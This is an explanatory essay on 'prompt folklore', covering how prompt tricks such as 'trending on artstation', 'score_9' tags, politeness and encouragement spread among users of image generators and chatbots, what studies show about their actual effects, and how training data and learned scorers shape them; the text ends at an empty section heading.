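# Prompt folklore: how popular prompt tricks spread, and how AI models and scoring systems change with them

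## What prompt folklore is and what it acts on

Prompt folklore is the phrases and rules that users of AI image generators and chatbots share to get better results, mostly without controlled tests and whether or not they work. A prompt is the text a user gives a model to tell it what to produce. Someone who wants a picture of a wizard fighting a dragon might type that and add "greg rutkowski, artstation, 8k", none of which describes the wizard. Greg Rutkowski is a Polish fantasy illustrator, ArtStation is a website where artists post their portfolios, and 8K is a display resolution, which doesn't affect how many pixels the generator produces. Someone with a physics question for a chatbot might likewise start by telling it that it is a brilliant physicist, or by insulting it. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put rude openings such as "Hey gofer, figure this out" before exam questions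 to see whether the answers changed.

Additions like those in the wizard prompt are modifiers, words that change the style or quality of an output but not its subject. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation* (Oppenlaender, 2022), based on three months among people making AI art, lists "trending on artstation" under "quality boosters", with "masterpiece" and "award-winning". *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) calls such terms "magic words" because they are common in prompts but add no real content.

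"Folklore" suits prompt tricks because of how they spread. De Seta's *A Hypothesis and Four Theses* recalls folklorists' view that songs and tales survive because people repeat them, change them, and keep some versions while dropping others. Gunderson (2026), in *Don't Worry About Formalities*, followed one chatbot prompt, "the eigenprompt", as people on the social network X reworked it in this way. A phrase can survive this process without being useful. Experts pass on folklore too. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said on a podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", and Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you* brought the remark to a wider audience. He may have been right, but the claim would need testing.

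How often people use a phrase doesn't show how much it helps. In September 2022, MIT Technology Review reported in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* that Rutkowski's name had been used as a prompt about 93,000 times, and Picasso's around 2,000 times or fewer. The figures came from Lexica, a site that tracked more than 10 million images and prompts from the generator Stable Diffusion. They don't mean that Rutkowski's name improves a picture more than forty times as much as Picasso's. Some of the reasons the article gives for his popularity could make his name more effective: he is prolific, and he described his uploads in English, which gave the model plenty of labelled examples. Another reason, unrelated to effect, is that an early generator called Disco Diffusion included his name in its example prompt, which Oppenlaender records as a lighthouse painting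 "by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade, Trending on artstation". Anyone who replaced only the lighthouse kept his name in the prompt.

Contingency measures a phrase's effect as the chance of a good result with the phrase minus the chance without it. If 30 in 100 pictures turn out well with "8k" in the prompt and 30 in 100 turn out well without it, the contingency is zero, no matter how many people use it. Counts of popular phrases cannot show contingency because they leave out both the results and the people who did not use the phrase.

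### How the models are trained

The effect of a word like "artstation" in a prompt depends on the examples the model was trained on, not on a rule an engineer wrote. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "trained rather than programmed", and the same is true of image generators.

For a text-to-image model, the training examples are pictures paired with text from the web. Stable Diffusion's came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion images compiled by a German nonprofit. The text may be a title, a caption or the alt text that web authors add for people who use screen readers. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture and has the network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its text. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats the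 process for a vast number of pictures. After training, the network can start from pure noise and a new prompt, and remove the noise in steps until a picture is left.

The text is useful in this process only as a clue to what the picture looks like, whatever the dictionary definitions of its words. If pictures that have "artstation" in their text tend to be polished fantasy scenes, the word will push a new picture in that direction. As Oppenlaender points out, users therefore have to imagine the picture as if it already existed on the web and guess how other people would have described it.

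Developers train a chatbot in stages, starting with an enormous body of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word), and the developers adjust the model's numbers to make the actual next word more probable. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) is about GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had been through only this stage. The paper argues that understanding a prompt requires first considering the context of the model's training. A good prompt for such a model looks like the beginning of a document in which the wanted answer would naturally follow.

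Afterwards, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on those predictions. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers also train the chatbot on problems whose answers a program can check. An insult at the start of a prompt could therefore affect the answer because of the kind of text that appeared alongside insults on the web, or because of the answers that raters preferred when a user was rude. It could also have no effect.

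### Why the same prompt gives different results

Image generators of this type start from random noise. A number called the seed determines the noise, so changing the seed changes the picture. Oppenlaender used an early system, VQGAN-CLIP, in which the same settings and seed always reproduce the same image. To show how a prompt grows, Oppenlaender started with "ufo landing", then added "daguerreotype", "trending on /r/art" and finally Rutkowski's name. Keeping the seed fixed removes one source of chance, but it does not show that a phrase helps on average, since a phrase that improves the picture from one seed may spoil the picture from another.

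A chatbot usually picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities the model has assigned. One different word early on changes the probabilities of every later word, so two runs of the same prompt can end in different answers. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers behind a study of expert-role prompts, told Knowledge at Wharton in *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that a hard question asked 25 or 30 times may get the right answer only a few times. Results can vary even when the prompt asks for a single letter in reply. Dobariya and Kumar ran their fifty multiple-choice questions this way on ChatGPT-4o, ten times for each tone. With the rudest openings, the score ranged from 82% to 86%, a difference of two questions.

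*How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting, notes that even a slight rephrasing may change the output. So a user who adds "8k" and sees a different picture has learned almost nothing about what "8k" does, because running the same prompt again or adding a neutral word instead would also have changed the picture.

A phrase that does nothing can also seem to work by chance. In records from the image generator Midjourney, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took a request to enlarge a picture as a sign that the user was satisfied, and found such requests for 25% of prompts. As a rough illustration, suppose every attempt has a one-in-four chance of pleasing the user, with or without the phrase. A user who tries the phrase five times then has a 76% chance of getting at least one good result and could credit the phrase for it.

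### Learned scorers

Nobody can look through billions of pictures or read every answer a chatbot produces in training, so developers use learned scorers in place of human judgement. These are models trained on human ratings or choices to give each output a number for quality. One type, the aesthetic predictor, rates how attractive an image is without using the prompt, so a picture of a dragon gets the same score whether the user asked for a dragon or a teapot. Another type, the preference model, is trained on people's choices between outputs made for the same prompt.

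The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn people's choices into scores. If two outputs have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a person picks the first is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give each output a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made.

Scorers have three uses. Developers use them to filter training data, keeping what scores well. LAION filtered LAION-5B in a broadly similar way, removing watermarked images and those that were not aesthetic, such as logos, according to the MIT Technology Review article. Developers also use scores as rewards during training, as in the last stage of training a chatbot. Finally, researchers use scorers to grade finished outputs, for instance to compare two prompts. A prompt optimiser, a program that searches for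 prompts that raise a chosen score, repeats this grading many times.

A quirk in the ratings can therefore affect more than one stage. Suppose the original raters gave high marks to glossy fantasy painting. A filter built on their ratings keeps more of it, a reward built on them trains the generator to produce more of it, and in a test that relies on the same scorer, "artstation" appears to improve pictures. The word would indeed raise the score, but people who wanted a plain photograph of a teapot might not see an improvement.

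### The loop, and when it would be co-evolution

These parts can form a loop. A user tries a phrase and, if they like the resulting picture, posts it with the prompt. Other users copy the phrase, often with changes. Developers may then use some of those prompts and ratings to build later models and scorers, and a later model may respond to the phrase differently.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) treats a feedback loop as a constant feature of recommenders, the programs that choose which videos or products to show. Users' choices make up the training data, and the trained recommender then influences their next choices. Such a loop is less certain for chatbots and image generators, because their developers have more freedom to choose what to train on. Outsiders often cannot tell which user records, if any, the developers used.

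Don-Yehiya and colleagues grouped Midjourney prompts into threads, each a run of attempts at one picture, and looked at the 645 threads with ten or more prompts. Over successive attempts, the prompts grew longer and, after an early dip, the share of magic words rose. The model stayed frozen throughout, so only the users adapted. The researchers warn that enlarged pictures and their prompts would be a tempting source of free human feedback, but that a model trained on them would become more "model-like", because users had already adapted their language to the old one. They did not observe Midjourney doing this.

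Biologists have argued for decades over what counts as coevolution. Yoder (2025), in *Don't ask "when is it coevolution?" — ask "how?"*, traces the strict usage to a 1980 note by the ecologist Daniel Janzen. On Janzen's definition, a trait in one population changes in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then changes in response to that change. The changes must be reciprocal and between two particular populations, but they need not be simultaneous, which suits software that arrives in separate releases. Yoder's earlier essay for the blog The Molecular Ecologist, *Don't ask "When is it coevolution?" — ask "How is it coevolution?"* (2023), adds that Janzen ruled out cases where only one side demonstrably exerts selection on the other and cases where two species merely have traits that fit.

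The second exclusion applies to the Rutkowski prompt. His English descriptions were on the web before Stable Diffusion existed, and he did not write them for people typing prompts. If his name worked, it was because captions and prompts happened to match, not because either had adapted to the other.

Co-evolution here means change in which each side alters what succeeds for the other, and for prompt folklore that comes down to two links:

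- Models or scorers change which phrases get good results, and users change their phrases because of it.
- Users' phrases, choices or ratings change a later model or scorer, so that different phrases succeed from those that would have succeeded without that data.

If only the first holds, users are adapting to a technology that changes for other reasons, such as more computing power or better captions. If only the second holds, models are changing to reflect habits that users formed for their own reasons. Both could also hold but for different phrases, which would not be enough either, because the change has to affect the same phrases or habits that caused it.

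Evidence for the first link is easier to collect, but it can be hard to interpret. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Politeness markers fell from 16.2% to 10.9% of requests, and among prompts that set a task, the share that named the action wanted fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. These declines look like users learning that newer models need less spelling out, but ChatGPT's public also grew greatly in those two years, and Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people changed their habits or different people were using it. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) avoided this problem with an experiment that gave people different generations of OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, at the same time. People with the newer model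 prompted differently and were more likely to reuse or refine their earlier prompts.

So far there is a mathematical model of the whole circuit, which *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses. In this model, a generator offers several candidates and a user picks one, with a probability that rises with its score (for two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry rule again). The picks train the next generator, while the user's taste drifts towards whatever the generator typically produces.

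The picking step alone can quickly make one style dominant. Suppose 60% of a generator's pictures are glossy and 40% plain, users see two at a time, and when the two differ they choose the glossy one three times in four. Trained only on the picks, the next generator makes 72% glossy pictures, the one after it 82%, and the one after that 89%. Wei and colleagues prove that when users' taste also drifts, a type of output with a large enough head start, in both the generator's output and the users' taste, eventually crowds out the rest. Mixing in enough fixed outside data at each round prevents this and leads every starting point to the same stable result. They assume this drift in taste, and support the assumption with other people's experiments on AI writing assistants. Their model does not include prompts, so users only choose among outputs that come straight from the generator.

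## How communities find and share prompt tricks

Users often borrow the wording of their prompts from other people. Oppenlaender notes that a finished picture doesn't show which words produced it. A newcomer who admires one therefore has to ask for the prompt, look for a published one or experiment. A phrase that someone worked out from the training data deserves more trust at first than one found by accident, because there is already a reason to expect it to work, while the other has only one good result to support it.

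### Guessing the caption

Oppenlaender studied AI artists in the last three months of 2021 by making 885 images with VQGAN-CLIP and following the Twitter hashtags under which other people posted theirs. The artists had to guess at captions, and one community guide, the "Traveler's Guide to the Latent Space", divided a prompt into five slots: medium, subject, artist, details and "image repository support". "Trending on artstation" fits the last slot. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and people who post a picture made with it are likely to mention it, so "Rendered in Unreal Engine" also works as a guess about captions.

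If captions connect words to pictures, prompts should give users less control where captions are missing. The Polish painter Zdzisław Beksiński had a recognisable style but never titled his paintings. According to Oppenlaender, early generators struggled to put a chosen subject into a picture in his style. That fits the caption explanation, although Beksiński's subjects are also strange enough to be hard to reproduce even with captions. Associations from the web could also be too strong. The word "love" tended to fill VQGAN-CLIP's pictures with heart shapes, which users removed by giving "heart" a negative weight to steer the picture away from that word.

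Other tricks had less to do with captions. Some users repeated themselves, as in "space whale. a whale in space" or "a very very very very beautiful landscape". Oppenlaender writes that the benefit is "not only an imagined effect", but reports no comparison with prompts that lack the repetition, and the explanation offered is about language models that get stuck repeating phrases, not image generators. Another artist added "control the soul" to a prompt about an orchestra conductor because he wanted "more wizard-ish imagery". Oppenlaender calls such additions "magic terms", meaning words unrelated to the subject that people add in the hope of a surprise (a narrower idea than the "magic words" of Don-Yehiya and colleagues). Such a term can hardly fail, because almost any odd picture will count as a surprise.

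Some artists also had favourite seed numbers, or matched the canvas size to the subject. Oppenlaender suggests that some of these habits are folk theories, beliefs about causes "that may or may not be true", while others came from experimentation. Outsiders can't tell the two kinds apart from the habit alone.

### Accidents

The Decoder's *Massive "Prompt Report" uncovers the weird world of prompting large language models* describes an accident in a survey of prompting by more than 40 researchers. In a case study for the survey, an experienced prompt writer spent about 20 hours getting GPT-4 to pick out forum posts by people who felt trapped, a warning sign of a suicidal crisis. The prompt included an email with background on the project, which the writer accidentally pasted in twice. Removing the second copy from the best prompt lowered its F1 score from 0.53 to 0.45. F1 runs from 0 to 1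 and falls when the model misses posts or flags the wrong ones. Replacing the names in the email with random ones lowered the score by about the same amount.

The researchers could not explain either drop, though the first reminded them of a known technique, telling a model to reread the question. Both drops are about twice the 0.04 that the score could vary when they reran the same prompt. But the drops come from one model and about a hundred posts, and the researchers reported only the first run of each version. A prompt with three copies of all the background material, each including the email once, scored 0.47, so more repetition did not bring more benefit. A program that automatically searched for prompts eventually beat the hand-written ones without using the email. The second copy of the email may have helped one particular prompt, but these results do not support a general rule that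 pasting things twice helps.

People who make images with AI also discover prompts by accident, and may value them for something other than reliability. For *The Prompt Artists* (2023), Chang, Druga and colleagues interviewed 11 heavy users of image generators at a US technology company. One participant's proudest achievement was a prompt made of random characters that had produced a beautiful picture. They were proud of the pairing of prompt and picture because it revealed something unexpected about the model, and for that the prompt only had to work once.

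Another of the artists, Dan Smith, noticed early on that the model drew limbs, fingers and paws badly, so he began asking for "tall grass" in his animal pictures to hide the feet. Anyone can understand why this works and check the picture to see whether it did.

### Templates

Five of the artists Chang and colleagues interviewed made prompt templates, which are prompts with blanks for other people to fill in. One template, by the designer Irina Blok, asks for an "audacious and whimsical fantasy house" with windows and doors, and users choose the object it is shaped like and its location. The location also affected the style of the house. A strawberry house in Paris got European-looking windows, and one in Tokyo got doors more typical of Japan.

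To make a template, an artist runs a prompt, picks out the good pictures and rewrites the prompt until it reliably produces similar ones. Some artists first pile up words with similar meanings, such as "high res", "DSLR", "crystal clear" and "photo realistic", then delete them until they have a short prompt that still gives similar pictures. This comes close to measuring how much the pictures depend on each word, but the method is rough because the artist judges by eye, knows which prompt made each picture, and decides how many pictures are enough.

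People who fill in a template's gaps have less reason to experiment, because a good template is meant to spare them that work. A useless word in the fixed part can therefore be copied along with the useful ones, just as Rutkowski's name was in Disco Diffusion's example prompt. Demand for ready-made help was high even at a technology company, where about three-quarters of the 161 users Chang and colleagues surveyed wanted a guide to building prompts.

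### Manners and motivation

Chatbots reply in ordinary language, and people bring to them habits that work on other people, such as encouragement, flattery and pleading. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) watched people who were not AI experts design chatbot prompts, and found that expectations from giving instructions to other people got in their way. The eigenprompt, a much-copied prompt that Gunderson followed on X, asks the model to respond dismissively to irritating requests. Gunderson points out that this assumes the model can feel irritated.

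*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (Battle and Gollapudi, 2024) was an early test of such phrases. Battle and Gollapudi put them in system messages, the instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. Each message could have an opening such as "You are highly intelligent", a description of the task, and a closing phrase ("This will be fun!", "Take a deep breath and think carefully" or "I really need your help!"). Any part could be left out. Counting omission as an option, there were five choices of opening, three of task description and four of closing, which made 60 combinations, including an empty message. They tried every combination on grade-school maths problems, with and without a prompt format that made the model reason step by step. The models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023 and far weaker than current ones. The table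 gives the number of right answers out of 100.

| Model | Step-by-step reasoning | Empty system message | Lowest and highest of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | No | 9 | 8 to 11 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 35 | 35 to 44 |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 7 | 7 to 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 47 | 41 to 49 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 18 | 16 to 18 |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 63 | 62 to 70 |

Reasoning step by step made far more difference than any choice of message. The messages' effects followed no consistent pattern across models, and Battle and Gollapudi concluded that "the only real trend may be no trend". With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral 7B never did worse with a message than without one, while the smaller Llama 2 did slightly worse with one on average. When the larger Llama 2 answered directly, no message did better than having none.

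The paper doesn't compare average scores by closing phrase, but its full list of scores makes this possible. Each closing phrase appeared in 15 messages, and another 15 had none. For the larger Llama 2 with step-by-step reasoning, messages without a closing phrase averaged 66.5 right answers out of 100. Those with "I really need your help!" averaged 67.1, about half a question more. Those with "Take a deep breath and think carefully" averaged 65.8, and those with "This will be fun!" averaged 65.3. The best single message scored 70 and contained no encouragement. It told the model that it was a professor of mathematics and should solve the problem. Somebody who had tried only that message and the empty one, which scored 63, might have become convinced that calling the model a professor improves its answers.

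### Search by program

Battle and Gollapudi then used a prompt optimiser from the software library DSPy. Each model helped write its own prompts, and the optimiser searched for the ones that scored best on a set of practice questions. They then tested the winning prompts on the questions they had used for the hand-written messages. Optimisers also exist for image prompts. Promptist, for example, searches for wording that gets higher scores from trained scoring models.

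With 50 practice questions, the larger Llama 2 model ended up with a prompt in the style of *Star Trek*. The system message asked for a course through "turbulence" to find "the source of the anomaly", and the answer had to begin with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle and Gollapudi took this as a sign that an apparent affinity for *Star Trek* can make the model better at maths.

Their own figures give little support to that. With the *Star Trek* prompt, the model got 33 of the 50 practice questions right, but only 26 of 50 new questions that had played no part in choosing the prompt. Every alternative did better on the new questions. The model got 30 right with no system message and between 28 and 34 with the hand-written messages. The optimiser had also changed how the answer began, so the results don't isolate the effect of the starship language.

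The best hand-written message also got fewer questions right on a different set. Battle and Gollapudi had picked it because it got 34 right on the questions where the *Star Trek* prompt got 26, but it got 22 right on the optimiser's practice questions. Each prompt looked good on the questions used to select it, as happens when people or programs try many prompts on few questions and keep the one that scores highest.

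Other winning prompts were odder. One told Mistral 7B to output "even" or "odd" depending on the sum of two numbers, which answers none of the maths problems. The model still got 39 of the 100 new questions right with it, compared with 35 without a message. A prompt for the smaller Llama 2 included a solution to the equation 2*x* + 3 = 7, described as "clever and creative", that wrongly gave *x* as 4 instead of 2. The model got five of ten new questions right with that prompt and four with no message.

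The optimiser, not a community, produced these phrases by trying many candidates and keeping whichever scored highest. This process can produce strange wording without a superstitious user. The wording still had a human source, since the models that proposed it had learned from human writing, which includes stories where starship captains keep logs. To be evidence of a hidden ability, a phrase chosen by a program must also keep working on new questions, and the *Star Trek* prompt didn't.

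### How phrases travel

On some platforms, people share prompts together with their results. Oppenlaender describes profile pages on Midjourney that show members' successful pictures next to the prompts used, a map for finding people with similar prompts, and "group jam" areas where members build on one another's work. Since the profiles show successful pictures, visitors can see which words appeared beside good pictures but not how often the same words led to bad ones.

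People also have reasons to give prompts away. The artists in the study by Chang and colleagues were proud to be the first to get a model to do something new, and sharing their prompts let others build on them. But Oppenlaender found that artists who sold their pictures, for instance as NFTs (digital certificates of ownership), might keep their prompts to themselves. Public collections therefore leave out some of the prompts that their owners thought most valuable.

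*Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI fortune-telling, draws on 232 posts and 23,340 comments from Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site similar to Instagram. All came from a search for the chatbot DeepSeek together with *xuanxue*, a catch-all term for mystical practices. In most of the topics they covered, from romance to exams, between 10% and 25% of the posts and comments asked for prompts ("Begging for the prompt, baby"), offered them or discussed them. The figures are approximate because a language model did the sorting, and its agreement with human readers was reasonable but not perfect.

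The lowest share was among human fortune-tellers advertising their services. Li and colleagues point out that a working prompt anybody could copy would make a paid reading less valuable, so these fortune-tellers, like the artists who sold pictures, had a motive to keep their methods private.

Users on Xiaohongshu helped one another debug fortune-telling prompts. When one complained of vague lottery predictions, another advised correcting DeepSeek until the results improved. A third thought it unrealistic to ask for the winning numbers and suggested asking for combinations of tickets instead. Rewording a prompt can't make DeepSeek able to predict which numbers will come up. In discussions of games that sell random prizes, people shared a template that asked DeepSeek for the exact minute at which to draw. Li and colleagues found that other users often reported whether such templates had worked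 for them.

Some of the questions had answers that no one could check. One user's prompt combined tarot, astrology and Chinese systems of divination to find out how many past lives she had lived, and asked for physical evidence of them on her body. Other people asked about the afterlife of a dead pet. No one could tell whether one prompt answered these questions more accurately than another, but a prompt could still produce a longer or more moving reply, which a user might easily mistake for a more accurate one. Exams, job offers and lottery draws do have results, and some users noticed when DeepSeek got them wrong. One complained that it had predicted a job offer by a date that had already passed.

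### How people test prompts

Li and colleagues found that some fortune-telling users tested chatbots by entering the same birth details in two separate chats, and lost faith when the answers differed. Others asked several chatbots the same question and took agreement as a sign of truth. But chatbots can agree because they learned the same fortune-telling lore from similar texts. Asking twice is a better test because opposite predictions can't both be right, although getting the same prediction twice doesn't show that it is right.

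A common Chinese fortune-telling method starts with a chart that the fortune-teller calculates from the time of birth. This calculation has a correct answer, and users who knew the method caught DeepSeek making mistakes in it. They blamed the chatbot and kept trusting the method. Li and colleagues note that believers may also blame a failed prediction on the prompt. Users who do this can respond to each failure by looking for a better prompt, without ever doubting the practice itself.

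Even so, about 43% of the posts and comments leaned towards believing in the readings, while 18% leaned towards disbelief and the rest were neutral or unclear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics are unlikely to be reading about fortune-telling, and that a startling success makes a better post than a dull failure. The figures therefore reflect the mood a newcomer would find on the site rather than how often the prompts worked.

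People with a practical task also test prompts loosely, so mysticism doesn't fully explain the habit. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues gave participants a prototype chatbot design tool that supported systematic comparison of prompts. The participants still tried ideas as they arose, and they tended to generalise too far from what they saw. Careful testing is dull, and somebody who wants a chatbot that behaves a little better may sensibly stop at the first version that seems to. This becomes a problem when that person passes the wording on as a rule.

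### Prompts as creative and social objects

People share prompts for other reasons besides getting more accurate answers. Gunderson reads them as creative and social objects in which users describe the relationship they want with a chatbot. The eigenprompt, for example, began as one person's custom instructions for ChatGPT, which apply to every conversation. With it, the user asks ChatGPT for sarcasm and disagreement in the slang of a particular circle on X, instead of its default politeness and eagerness to please. The October 2024 version had about 7,700 bookmarks, and two other versions had around 3,300 each. Users also wrote their own versions and compared the results.

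In February 2025 somebody posted advice from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on dancing to electronic music. Many people who replied ignored the advice and asked how the person had got Claude to write like that, while others recognised the eigenprompt from its tone ("can smell eigenprompt from a mile out"). For these users the prompt was partly a sign of belonging. Gunderson calls it "algorithmic folklore", borrowing de Seta's term for creative practices in which people and automated systems share control of the result.

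Some of the artists Chang and colleagues interviewed also judged a prompt partly as a piece of writing. Ian Fischer counted "a photo of an owl turning into a croissant. f2.2" as a success because it was short enough to serve as the picture's title. He considered his "bananasaurus rex" a failure because it took several sentences of description to produce. A controlled test of picture quality would not measure that difference.

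Tone is also much easier to check than accuracy. A user who asks for sarcasm can see within a reply or two whether the chatbot is being sarcastic, and readers on X could recognise the result without seeing the prompt. Some instructions in the eigenprompt are harder to check. One tells the model to return "!!!!" if its developer's policies prevent a straightforward answer, which Gunderson treats as a folk theory about how these systems work. If the exclamation marks never appear, the user cannot tell whether no policy applied or the model failed to follow the instruction.

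## Why a phrase can change what a model produces

What a phrase does depends on how developers trained the model and how the model calculates its output. On that basis, phrases fall into four kinds:

- Caption words, such as "artstation", appeared in training captions more often with good pictures than with poor ones.
- Planted tags, such as "score_9", are labels that developers wrote into training captions so that users could ask for quality by name.
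- Computation phrases, such as "think step by step", change how much calculation the model does before it answers, or what that calculation can draw on.
- Phrases with no reliable effect alter individual outputs without improving them on average.

The same phrase can affect different models for different reasons. Stable Diffusion learned "masterpiece" from its training captions, but the makers of several anime image generators deliberately added the word to their training images as a tag.

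### Caption words

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer trains an image generator on 10,000 captioned pictures, 100 of which have "artstation" in the caption. People would rate 60% of those 100 pictures highly, but only 20% of the rest. The training doesn't use any ratings, but because highly rated pictures are more common with "artstation", the generator learns to make that sort of picture more often when the word is in the prompt. If its output mirrored the training data exactly, people would rate 60% of its pictures highly with the word and 20% without it, a difference of 40 percentage points.

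Now suppose the developer deletes "artstation" from all 100 captions and trains a new generator on the same pictures. The 2,040 good pictures still make up 20.4% of the collection, but none of their captions contain the word. The new generator makes good pictures about 20% of the time whether or not the user types "artstation". The word might still have a faint effect, because many generators use a separately trained program to turn the prompt into numbers, and that program may have learned the word from other captions.

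Real captions fit the first half of this story. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (2022), a study of image generators that copy their training pictures, names "art station" and "35mm" among the phrases that appear widely in LAION's captions. That doesn't show that pictures with those phrases in their captions were better than others. *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023) found ArtStation mentioned in 63% of 72,980 Stable Diffusion prompts. It attributes the popularity of such words to the detailed labels that the site encourages for people with disabilities, a plausible but unproven explanation.

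The vanishing effect is also more of a prediction than a finding. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) warn that a model trained without "artstation" in its captions "may not respond" to the word. They don't test this, but give it as a reason for removing such words from test prompts. For other reasons, some developers have moved towards detailed machine-written captions, which are unlikely to mention that a picture was trending on a website. *Dimba* (2024) describes a generator trained on 90% machine-written captions and 10% original ones.

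In blind comparisons, people preferred Stable Diffusion's pictures when the prompts included popular modifiers. Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2022), in *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them*, collected the 100 most common modifiers from the generator's Discord chat server and searched for the best combination of up to 15. Paid workers saw two sets of four pictures made from the same description and chose the more attractive set without knowing the modifiers. The search covered 56 combinations, ranked from 1 (worst) to 56 (best). Prompts with no modifiers had an average rank of 3.5, those with the 15 most popular modifiers had 14.25, and those with the best combination had 43.6. The three kinds of prompt ranked in the same order on 12 new descriptions.

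The best combination included "trending on artstation", but the workers judged whole combinations, so we can't tell from the test how much that phrase contributed. When Pavlichenko and Ustalov estimated the importance of each modifier, "colorful background" ranked highest. That phrase arguably just describes what should be in the picture, so its effect can be explained without a theory about captions.

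*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) tested the effect of artists' names more directly, by removing the name from a prompt and keeping the seed and every other word the same. Each name had less effect in more complex prompts and in prompts with several names. One generator, PixArt, matched the artists' real styles less closely than two versions of Stable Diffusion did. A name that transforms the image produced by the prompt "a castle" may therefore have little effect at the end of a forty-word prompt, or in another generator.

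A word in a prompt also brings in whatever else the pictures captioned with it had in common. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) reports that adding an artist's name to a request for a portrait of a beautiful woman could change the medium, the colours and often the woman's apparent race. Oppenlaender notes that people often add Rutkowski's name only to improve quality, though a trained viewer may still recognise his style.

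Current generators still respond to wording. In *Qwen-Image-PE* (2026), a program that rewrote users' prompts raised the benchmark score of the generator Qwen-Image-2.1 from 54.36 to 62.17. The program rewrote whole prompts, so the gain doesn't show that any stock phrase works.

### Planted tags

People who use caption words in prompts have to guess which words went with good pictures. Some developers of anime generators removed the guesswork by adding quality words to the training captions. Park, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Illustrious*, did this with pictures from Danbooru, a website where volunteers label illustrations in detail. They ranked the pictures by score and added "worst quality" to the captions of roughly the bottom 8% and "masterpiece" to those of the top 8%, with four grades in between. They adjusted the cut-offs because typical scores varied over time and between categories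 of content. In their generator, "masterpiece" therefore reflects a picture's score rather than an expert's judgment of its artistic merit.

Park and colleagues also kept most of the low-quality pictures. This gave the generator a wider range of things to draw. It also made the quality tags informative, because a tag for excellence would distinguish nothing if every training picture were excellent.

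The tag "score_9" comes from Pony Diffusion, a generator for cartoon, animal and human characters. Its developer, AstraliteHeart (2024), explained the tag on Discord and in an article, *What is score_9 and how to use it in Pony Diffusion*. Users' scores on picture websites favoured sexual content and certain characters regardless of quality, so AstraliteHeart spent weeks rating about 20,000 pictures from 1 to 5, trained an aesthetic predictor on the ratings and used it to score the whole collection. In the captions, the best pictures got "score_9" and slightly less good ones "score_8", so everybody who used the tags relied on one person's idea of quality.

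For version 6, AstraliteHeart wanted users to be able to ask for pictures above a given quality level, so he gave every top picture the same string of six tags, from "score_9" and "score_8_up" down to "score_4_up". Because these tags always appeared together on the best pictures, the model learned to associate quality with the whole string instead of its parts. AstraliteHeart compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from the people asking the questions. The mistake was discovered more than halfway through about three months of training, so the string was kept.

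According to the official page for *Pony Diffusion V6*, "score_9" by itself has "a much weaker effect" than the full string of six nearly identical tags at the start of a prompt, and the model needs no other quality modifiers such as "hd" or "masterpiece". The string's effect has a documented cause in the captions used to train the model. According to the community guide *Prompting for score_*, this applies only to models trained with the same captions. In other models, "score_9" may still change the picture, as almost any added text does, but their training did not connect it with quality.

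NovelAI, a commercial image generator, adds planted tags to every prompt unless the user turns the setting off. The tags it adds depend on the model version. In the lists on its help page *Add Quality Tags Toggle*, "masterpiece" appears for the first models, is absent for V2 to V4, and returns for V4.5. A quality tag makes the new picture more like the training pictures that carried it. Another NovelAI help page, *Image Generation Basics & Prompt Basics*, says that quality tags "pull higher quality data", but the generator doesn't fetch any data when someone types a prompt.

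The new picture may also resemble them in ways other than quality. NovelAI warns that its automatic tags may push pictures towards anime characters, and an unofficial guide, *Image Generation*, links "amazing quality" to more sexual content.

Developers know what they put in the captions, so their accounts are good evidence that the link between tag and quality exists, but weaker evidence of how much a tag helps. NovelAI's *Tagging* illustrates "best quality" and "worst quality" with one picture of each, and AstraliteHeart gives no figures for the difference between the full string and "score_9" alone.

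Anima, an anime image generator released in 2026, was trained with two sets of quality tags, one based on human scores ("masterpiece") and the other on an aesthetic predictor from the Pony project ("score_9"). In *Pony scoring system concerns*, shiboishi objected that users would get good anatomy only with the high-score tags, and that these tags also overpower the style of any artist the user names. Anima's developer, CircleStone Labs, replied that it had randomly left out the quality tags half the time during training, so the model had also learned to draw without them.

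CircleStone Labs then made a second version, Anima-Aesthetic, through further training on only high-quality pictures, with every quality tag removed from their captions. The developer advises users that this version needs no quality tags and that the score tags can push its pictures "too hard into slop territory". Unlike in the invented example, the developer left out the poor pictures as well as the tags, so users get high-quality pictures by default, without having to ask for them.

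### Phrases that change the computation

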